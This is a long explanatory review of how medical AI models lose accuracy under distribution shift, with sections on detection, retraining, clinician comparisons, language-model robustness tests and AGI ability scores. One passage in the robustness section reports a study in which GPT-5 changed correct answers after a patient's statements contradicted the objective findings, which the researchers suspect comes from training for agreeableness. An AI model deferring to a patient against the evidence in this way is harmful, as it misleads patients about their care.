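Practice-invariant training reduced calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, by 29% compared with ordinary training. At the new hospital, AUROC fell by 0.046 for the ordinary model and 0.025 for the practice-invariant one, so the method removed nearly half of the drop. It also made a patient's hospital much harder to identify from the list of numbers, as Zhang and Li intended. A simple classifier named the correct hospital 72% of the time after ordinary training and 40% after practice-invariant training. Random guessing among three hospitals of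 equal size would be right 33% of the time.

However, the gain comes from a single held-out hospital, and Zhang and Li give no uncertainty ranges. In describing the experiment, they also don't explain how they set the strength of the two penalties. If they used scores from the held-out hospital to set it, the reported gain is overstated.

Zhang and Li also assume that a hospital's way of working affects what staff record but not what happens to the patient, which is doubtful for these outcomes. A hospital that sends people home early will probably see more of them again within 30 days, and one that responds quickly to warning signs should have fewer deaths. Two patients in the same condition can then have different risks at different hospitals, and a model that ignores the hospital can't give the right risk for both. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *All models are local*.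 They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given how much patients and care differ between them.

In Butler and colleagues' causal framework, developers use their own knowledge instead of a penalty. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and add a square for whatever differs between places or periods, with an arrow to each variable it directly affects. In one example, the model predicts lung cancer diagnoses. If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors catch some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so Butler and colleagues draw an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. A developer who trusts this graph has a reason to rely on smoking history and to be cautious about using weight loss as a predictor.

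The advice is reliable only if the graph is correct. Wider screening would also find cancers in people who would not otherwise have been tested yet, so more people with a given smoking history would get a diagnosis. The graph then needs a second arrow, from the policy to the diagnosis, and smoking history is no longer a stable predictor either. Nobody can detect the missing arrow from records that predate the policy change. The framework is conceptual, so it has no measured gain to compare with Zhang and Li's.

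### Detecting a shift without outcomes

Subasri and colleagues looked for warning signs in a model's inputs and predictions, which a hospital has well before it learns the outcomes. Their model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks and updates the estimate every 24 hours. Its 91 inputs include laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

Comparing 91 inputs between two groups of patients is awkward, since a few will differ by chance. The team therefore compared only the model's predictions. They ran the model on a reference group, such as patients from earlier years, and on a recent group, then measured how far apart the two sets of predictions were. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

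MMD² = (average similarity within the reference group) + (average similarity within the recent group) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups)

In practice, similarity is close to 1 for two patients with nearly equal predicted risks and falls towards 0 as the risks move apart. A simpler version counts two patients as similar (1) if their risks are both above 20% or both below it, and as different (0) otherwise. If 10% of the reference patients and 30% of the recent ones are above 20%, the average similarity is 0.82 within the reference group, 0.58 within the recent group and 0.66 between them, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if both groups had the same share of patients above 20%.

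Small differences also arise by chance. A common way to allow for this is to shuffle all the patients into two random groups, recalculate MMD², and repeat a thousand times. If fewer than ten shuffles give 0.08 or more, the difference is significant at the 1% level and the hospital gets an alert.

Subasri and colleagues chose this combination of predictions and MMD because it worked best on shifts they created by adding noise to the data or swapping features. They then applied it to the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020.

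The test detected shifts between age groups, with larger differences for younger patients, and shifts for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care institutions. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). It found no shift between men and women, or when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a kind of change that doctors have had trouble adapting to.

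The choice of time window affected whether the researchers detected a shift during the pandemic. They found none when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, but moving a 14-day window along the records revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

### Harmless alerts and undetected harm

After some of the Toronto shifts, the model performed much worse for particular groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer testing. The researchers looked at many groups of diagnoses, and their error margins come from retraining the model five times, which doesn't account for chance differences between patients. The biggest drops may therefore be exaggerated.

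Other shifts do little or no harm. If a ward starts to admit more young patients, the predicted risks correctly go down. With enough patients, the test will also flag differences too small to matter. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One, an informaticist who calculates whether their institution's predictions are drifting, said "they always do", for reasons as ordinary as people getting more done on Mondays than on Fridays. The informaticist's team sets thresholds that allow for such patterns and considers retraining only when the drift exceeds them.

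A harmful shift can also leave the predictions unchanged. If a new drug halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, the model makes the same predictions and MMD² stays at zero, although every predicted risk is now twice the true one. A better detector wouldn't help, because the unlabelled data don't contain the information needed to detect the change. Ben David and colleagues' impossibility results rest on the same problem. Two changes can also offset each other. If a hospital admits sicker patients but orders fewer of the tests that would show it, the predictions may look much the same as last year's.

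In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined whether detected data shifts and changes in model accuracy occur together, using records of more than 40,000 patients from a Boston hospital. They trained a separate model to predict deaths in hospital for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each one on all twelve years. They then grouped the years twice, once by how similar the data were and once by how similarly the models performed. The two groupings matched significantly, and the main break in the data came at the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes.

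This match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring years tend to be alike in most respects, so almost any two measures that change over time will both split into early and late years. The statistical test treats the years as independent, so it overstates how surprising the match is. The models also used diagnosis and procedure codes as inputs, which made them unusually exposed to a change of coding system.

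### Retraining in Toronto

Detecting a shift doesn't repair the model. Subasri and colleagues tested two repairs on the Toronto records, and both of them need outcomes.

The first method was transfer learning, in which a model learns from several hospitals and then gets further training at the one where it will work. During this fine-tuning, the researchers adjusted only the network's last layer. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospital patients, including their own.

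More data didn't always help. As the researchers fine-tuned a model on more patients from community hospitals, it became steadily less accurate at academic ones. One academic hospital did best with a model trained without data from one of the other hospitals. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients from a mainly palliative care group, for whom the model was least accurate. A hospital that joins a shared training scheme may therefore need to choose which hospitals to train with.

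The second repair was to update the model whenever the MMD test detected a shift. The researchers simulated this day by day on records from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by a shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best results came from training on the latest 60 days of patients. Longer training led to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model lost what it had learnt from earlier patients. Updating on all recent patients worked better than updating only on those the model had flagged or whose outcomes it had predicted correctly.

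The size of the benefit is unclear. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups the paper lists, and the other repairs gained 0.04 or 0.05, so the 0.44 figure is probably a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data they used to measure the gain, which would make any gain look larger than a hospital should expect.

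### Recalibration and local fine-tuning

Many hospitals have too few patients to retrain a network, but recalibration needs much less data. The hospital leaves the model as it is, fits the line used to check calibration to its own recent patients, and uses that line to correct the predicted risks. As long as the slope β is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't improve the AUROC. Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks, as System A in Kopanitsa's study did at first.

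If only the overall level of risk has changed, the hospital needs to estimate just the intercept α. If 10% of patients have the outcome, the hospital can place the average risk between about 8% and 12% with data on 1,000 patients. With 100 patients, the range is about 5% to 18%, and a correction based on such an uncertain estimate could make the model worse.

Youssef and colleagues argue that what they call recurring local validation should replace external validation as the main test of a hospital model. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model without showing staff the predictions, and compares them with what happens to the patients. It fine-tunes the model on the data from this period, switches it on and repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use.

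They did not run a trial of the process. As evidence that a little local data can be enough, they cite a study that adapted a general deterioration model to COVID-19 patients using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. The stronger results of Epic's locally fine-tuned version 2 also fit their argument, though fine-tuning may explain only part of the gain.

The process is also hard for small hospitals to follow. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 4% has 40 cases. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A yearly check would therefore detect only a dramatic decline. Such a hospital has to rely partly on results from elsewhere, a practice Youssef and colleagues want to move away from.

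### Updates that learn from the model's own effects

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and 400 of them deteriorate while it runs without alarms. After the hospital switches on the alarms, staff treat such patients early and only 200 in 1,000 deteriorate. If the hospital then recalibrates the model on the new records, the predicted risk for such patients drops to 20%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, they no longer trigger alarms, so staff stop treating them early and 400 in 1,000 deteriorate again.

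Monitoring can mislead a hospital in the same way. In this example, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 40% to 20% because the alarms are working, but a dashboard would make the model look much less accurate.

Data from a silent period don't have this problem, but they go out of date. A hospital could instead mute the alarm for a small random share of patients, which would show what happens without it. But this would deny those patients a warning that might help them, so an ethics committee might well object.

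Subasri and colleagues say that continual updating risks creating feedback loops. Their experiment couldn't measure this risk, because they simulated the updates on old records of patients whose treatment hadn't been based on the model's predictions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found limited mature evidence from systems used in routine care. The case for frequent updates is therefore based mostly on simulations that leave out feedback loops.

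### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association asks US hospitals about this in its yearly information technology survey. In 2024, hospitals that used predictive models gave these answers.

| | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most, independent hospitals | All or most, hospitals in a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
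| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluated or monitored after deployment | 79% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Very few hospitals said they did no testing. More said they didn't know, including 15% for accuracy and 18% for monitoring. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and they described their own practice, so the true rates of testing and monitoring may be lower.

Like the 2024 version, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question about tests on data "from your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large system can therefore answer yes if the test took place at the system's main hospital, even though the two could differ as much as Ng's two hospitals did. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed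 the 2025 answers on adoption but not on testing. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 74% had models from the company that supplies their medical record software, and 55% had models they had developed themselves.

The experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed widely recognised that models get worse over time, but described monitoring as occasional and improvised. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre recalled that about five years earlier, nobody there monitored anything, and that monitoring began with a yearly check of each model. Another participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

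Both accounts can be true, since a hospital that looks at each model once a year can report in the survey that it monitors all of them. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, because Owens and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. But all the participants do some academic research, and many work at well-resourced institutions, where monitoring is probably better than average. Even there, the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models.

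Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum. Doctors, software staff, developers and managers all play some part in a model's use, but none of them is clearly responsible for maintaining it. New tools also tend to bring more money and prestige than the upkeep of old ones. The researchers suggest that some ignorance may be strategic, because institutions are not always liable for harm they can claim not to have known about. Their interviews show that people knew about the risk and did little about it, but a lack of staff and money could also explain the inaction.

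### Rules on updating medical devices

Regulators have to decide whether an updated model is still the product they authorised. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. According to *From scanner to scalpel*, this plan sets out in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will develop, test and introduce them. The regulator keeps its oversight under the plan, according to the paper. A manufacturer could, for example, plan to retrain a model on each hospital's data and release the new version only if it passes a stated test.

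Such a plan can specify how to update the model without predicting every shift. This allows an update during a pandemic, if the planned method and tests still make sense when the patients change so quickly. The plan does not require a hospital to check whether the model works on the hospital's own patients. *From scanner to scalpel* notes that many health systems leave key decisions about validation and safety to individual organisations. A review of US rules, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, lists weak monitoring after deployment as one of four critical gaps.

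The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Once the relevant rules apply, a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale won't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the time of the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

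## AI compared with clinicians, and trials with patients

A model that loses accuracy at a new hospital may still be more accurate than the doctors there. Testing Ng's contrast between models and doctors requires cases from both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

### A review of 171 studies

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, searched MEDLINE, a database of medical research, for studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. They found 510 studies, of which 171, covering 209,772 patients, gave enough detail about accuracy and patients. In each study, AI and clinicians judged the same cases.

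| Where the patients came from | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country or city where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI and clinicians were really equally accurate.

The clinicians' accuracy is nearly the same in both rows, while AI's is almost nine points lower in the second. This is the pattern we would expect from Ng's story. But the rows come from different studies, with different models and diseases, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one model's accuracy fell. The studies date from 2000 to 2024, and deep-learning models scored 83.9% overall, against 78.9% for simpler ones. If the simpler models were more common in the second row, AI would score lower there even without distribution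 shift. Harder cases are a less likely explanation, because they should have lowered the clinicians' score too.

It's also unclear whether the clinicians faced anything unfamiliar. If they worked at the hospitals that supplied the cases, only the model was in a new setting. A fair test of Ng's claim would also test the radiologist at the older hospital. The review's categories are much coarser than his example. Two hospitals on the same street would both fall in the first row, where AI was ahead.

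The data in the second row are too imprecise to show whether AI and clinicians were equally accurate. The P value of 0.45 implies that the gap of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the data fit anything from AI being 8 points worse to 3.5 points better. The problem is clearer in the results for lower-middle-income countries, where AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. That gap is about as large as AI's lead in the first row, but it isn't significant (P = 0.48), because only about eight studies came from those countries.

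Chen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that AI loses its advantage in unfamiliar populations but stays at roughly human level. The data can't establish that it stays at that level. To show that AI is no worse than clinicians, researchers must decide beforehand how large a deficit they would accept, then collect enough cases to rule out a larger one. The review also warns that matching clinicians may be a low bar in places with few specialists and poor equipment.

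The change of 7.8 points, from AI leading by 5.6 to trailing by 2.2, probably reflects a real difference between the two groups of studies. Chen and colleagues report no test of this change, but a rough calculation from their P values gives it a standard error of at most about 3.4 points. Chance alone would then produce a change that large about 2% of the time or less. This calculation assumes that the studies are independent, but some of them may have tested the same model or used the same dataset. Distribution shift is the obvious candidate for the difference, though the review can't separate it from other possible causes.

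The literature search ended in January 2024, and most of the models were built for a single task, usually reading images. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to language models.

### One model and its human colleagues, eight years apart

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* by comparing one model with human readers at the same clinics before and after a change. The model was version 1.2 of Google's system for mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people normally read each mammogram.

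The team first ran the model on stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The model flagged 54.1% of the women who had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that nobody found until years later. The model's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2% for the first reader.

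In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers connected the model to two of these services without showing the readers its answers. They had chosen its threshold for each service using the older data. After about two weeks, they checked how many women it would have recalled for further tests and set a new threshold.

| | AI recall rate, old threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI recall rate, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
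|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

With the old threshold, the model would have recalled 123 of every 1,000 women at service 2. The first reader recalled 53 per 1,000, and screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000. The model still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. As with the chest X-ray and sepsis models, only the threshold had failed to transfer, but resetting it only partly worked. The team wanted the model's recall rate to be within two percentage points of the first reader's, and at service 2 it stayed more than five points above.

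New equipment was probably one cause. Even in the older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine by the same manufacturer.

Kelly and colleagues found that the readers had also changed, becoming more specific since 2016, especially at service 2. Nobody had to reset them, which is better evidence for Ng's view than anything in the 171 studies. But the services had kept reading mammograms throughout those eight years, so their staff could get used to the new machines gradually, while the model's threshold came from 2016. A closer human equivalent would be a radiologist who stopped work in 2016 and came back in 2023. The test was also short and included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether the model's advantage in finding them had grown or shrunk.

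### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also fail because it never gets a usable image. The best-known example is Google's earlier system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist for review, a process that could take up to ten weeks. The model was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

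In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics to learn how well a system that examines photographs of patients' eyes fitted the clinics' work. The following details come from MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected got no result and had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave.

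Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image before analysing it. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and that the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The rejections were a safeguard against distribution shift. Clinicians are supposed to show similar caution with unfamiliar images, and a confident guess could have been worse than a rejection. But the laboratory test did not account for the problems that rejections would cause in clinics. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. A doctor in the same room could have turned off a lamp or asked the patient to come back after lunch.

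*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a good result from the same programme. The study followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists read the same images as the model, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

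In ordinary clinics, the model read photographs at least as well as specialists from the region did. This is consistent with the nurses' complaints, because a system can be very accurate on the images it can grade and still send many healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. The study excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes, and it counted an ungradable image as one reason for referral. In all, almost a third of patients were referred. The study was not a randomised trial, so it can't show whether faster screening saved anyone's sight.

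### Trials of breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can still perform well in routine care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

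Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

Unlike the review of 171 studies, MASAI had a preset limit for judging whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the control. The data had to rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% above the control group's. The observed rate with AI was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

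The screening trial did show higher sensitivity with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and a 44.3% lower reading workload for radiologists with AI. The difference in cancers found just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning.

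MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. Nobody was screened by AI alone, so the trial provides little evidence of how the model would have done without radiologists. Because it tested one system in one country, it also can't show how well such systems transfer to other settings.

The evidence from other countries comes from screening programmes whose results weren't randomised. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for two of them. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after AI was introduced, while the share of women with a false alarm fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 and screening without it found 5.7, with almost the same recall rate. Other differences, such as different patients or more experienced staff, may account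 for some of these gains. But it's unlikely that AI failed to work in both countries and something else made up for it each time.

These systems worked better in new settings than the sepsis alarms did, partly because their images are unusually uniform. Screening programmes take the same four views of every woman, for the same purpose, whether or not she feels ill. Google's system rejects images that don't fit this pattern, including those with missing views or breast implants. The data available to a sepsis model, by contrast, depend on which tests a doctor ordered that day.

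The signs of cancer also seem to be much the same across countries. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares results from Norway's screening programme, where three commercial systems had AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.928 and a model trained on Norwegian data had 0.925. Local training brought no visible advantage, though the figures come from separate studies, which may have included different women.

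The harm from a changed environment also depends on how hospitals use the AI. In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. If a new mammography machine had raised the AI's scores, more images would have gone to a second radiologist, which wastes time but doesn't by itself alarm a healthy woman. If the machine had lowered the scores, one radiologist could still have caught the cancer. The same shift in scores would do more harm if the AI acted alone.

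Even for mammograms, a hospital can't assume that AI will perform well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found a pooled AUROC of about 0.89 for AI alone, but estimated that it could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither the year of publication nor the study design explained the spread.

### Exam questions with small changes

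Developers train large language models on text from a very wide range of sources, so few medical topics are completely new to them. If narrow training data were the whole problem, these models should cope much better with change. Researchers can test this by altering a familiar exam question while keeping the medicine the same.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which it was for 68 questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of each of these questions.

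All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points (the article's text and table differ on which lost the most). Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That's plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because a candidate has to be sure that every other option is wrong instead of just picking the one that looks best. No doctors took the test, but they would probably lose marks on the altered questions too.

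In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both doctors and language models on 100 questions they had written. Each question suggests a routine answer but contains a fact that rules it out. One describes a patient on blood thinners who seems likely to have a brain bleed but has no brain. Another involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, and the model o1 suggested measuring the pressure on the forehead, which isn't possible.

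Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. The models were overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer each time the researchers repeated a question.

This is direct evidence that people coped better with unfamiliar questions than models did, at least those available in December 2024. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because the researchers designed the questions around the weaknesses of language models. Questions designed around the weaknesses of tired doctors could have favoured the models. The physicians' score of 66% is also unimpressive, since the questions required only knowledge that medical students learn early. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20.

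Later models still have this problem. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) describes a test in which researchers added patient statements that contradicted the objective findings. GPT-5 changed nine of its answers. The three other frontier models all stayed correct in five of those cases, so those five weren't simply too hard. The researchers suspect that training for agreeable conversation made GPT-5 too willing to believe the patient, but they would need to compare versions with and without that training to confirm it.

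Tests outside medicine have had similar results. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the wording of questions from six general benchmarks, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest drops despite a high starting score. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors, and GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points of accuracy in its thinking mode, more than any other frontier set-up tested, including its own standard mode. Longer reasoning went with smaller losses when Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options but with a larger loss when questions had typing errors, so a model that resists one kind of change may not resist another.

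Accuracy can also understate how often a model changes its answers. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of altered prompt made GPT-4.1 Nano change about 19.5% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 8 points, because not every change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share of changed answers may matter more to a patient who asks the same question twice in different words.

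None of these tests gave the same altered medical questions to a 2024 model and a 2026 one, so we can't tell from them how much models have improved. The test of GPT-5.4 put typing errors in general questions, not medical ones, and a five-point difference between two medical tests could be due to their different questions.

### Patients and doctors who use chatbots

The writer of an exam question already knows which facts matter, and includes the patient's age, the symptoms, how quickly they began and the test results. A worried person at home may leave out a symptom that would change the answer because they don't know it is important. This is a distribution shift, since the inputs are very different even though the medicine is the same.

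Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots on their own identified medical problems with 95% accuracy. Volunteers did worse when they assessed a medical problem with a chatbot than with a Google search. Science News attributes this to the way the volunteers wrote their prompts.

The volunteers are only partly to blame for the result. When a patient mentions a headache, a doctor asks when it started and whether it came on suddenly. A chatbot that answered an incomplete question without asking for the missing details would share responsibility, and a later version that asked more questions might do much better. The study compared the chatbot with a search engine, so it doesn't show whether doctors handle vague descriptions better than AI does. To find out, researchers would need to have some volunteers describe the same problem to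 a doctor by text message.

Doctors should be better at choosing what to tell a model, but the evidence on doctors' use of language models is weaker than the evidence on AI help with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates help with images from help with open-ended reasoning, where a clinician has to turn scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. Among tasks that involve detecting something in an image or during a procedure, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues in which generative AI made the correct diagnosis 52.1% of the time and was no better than physicians overall. Kim and colleagues mention a large study of real emergency-room visits in which language models' recommendations were also of limited quality. Both results predate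 the newest models.

Broad training seems to have shifted part of the problem from the model to the exchange between person and system. A chatbot that can name the illness from a full description has the medical knowledge but fails to get that description from the patient. The Thai clinics had much the same trouble with photographs. But some of the problem is still in the models, because they lost a third of their marks on a test that involved no conversation when "None of the other answers" became the right choice.

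## Measuring AI against the full range of human mental abilities

Reading mammograms and answering medical questions are a tiny part of what people can do. To find out how much of the rest AI systems can match, researchers need a list of human abilities and a way to test each one. A large group of academics and AI researchers, Google DeepMind, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have each published such a list since 2025. The lists overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether to include physical skills, how to compare machines with people, and whether to combine the results into one score.

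### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as working memory, which includes narrower ones like remembering a short list of words.

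The definition has ten broad abilities worth ten points each. Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores in October 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
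| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly made-up facts |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Mostly visual reasoning and recognition |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Mostly rhythm, music and speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

In the storage tests, the AI must recall something from an earlier session, such as a shopping list or the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on all of them. The retrieval tests include trick questions, such as one about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned.

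One of the narrow abilities, which *A Definition of AGI* calls adaptation, is related to what Ng's radiologist does at the older hospital. The paper's example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which a person sorts cards without knowing the rule, hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and has to notice when the rule changes. Adaptation is worth one point out of 100, so a system could fail this test and still score 99%. GPT-5 didn't earn the point.

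The points a system receives depend partly on the grader's judgement. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by trying the tasks on it or using the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

The profile is also old by AI standards. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. Those figures describe GPT-5, so they can't be used to determine what newer systems lack.

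### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with the total.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. By this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%.

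Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these approaches. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, the following formula gives a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the more the weakest abilities pull down the result. Fourati's coherence-based measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

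The formula is undefined when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This is why his table lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the true value is 0%. He also starts from a total of 58%, one point above the current figure. With the current scores and the zeros left in place, the coherence-based measure is about 22%.

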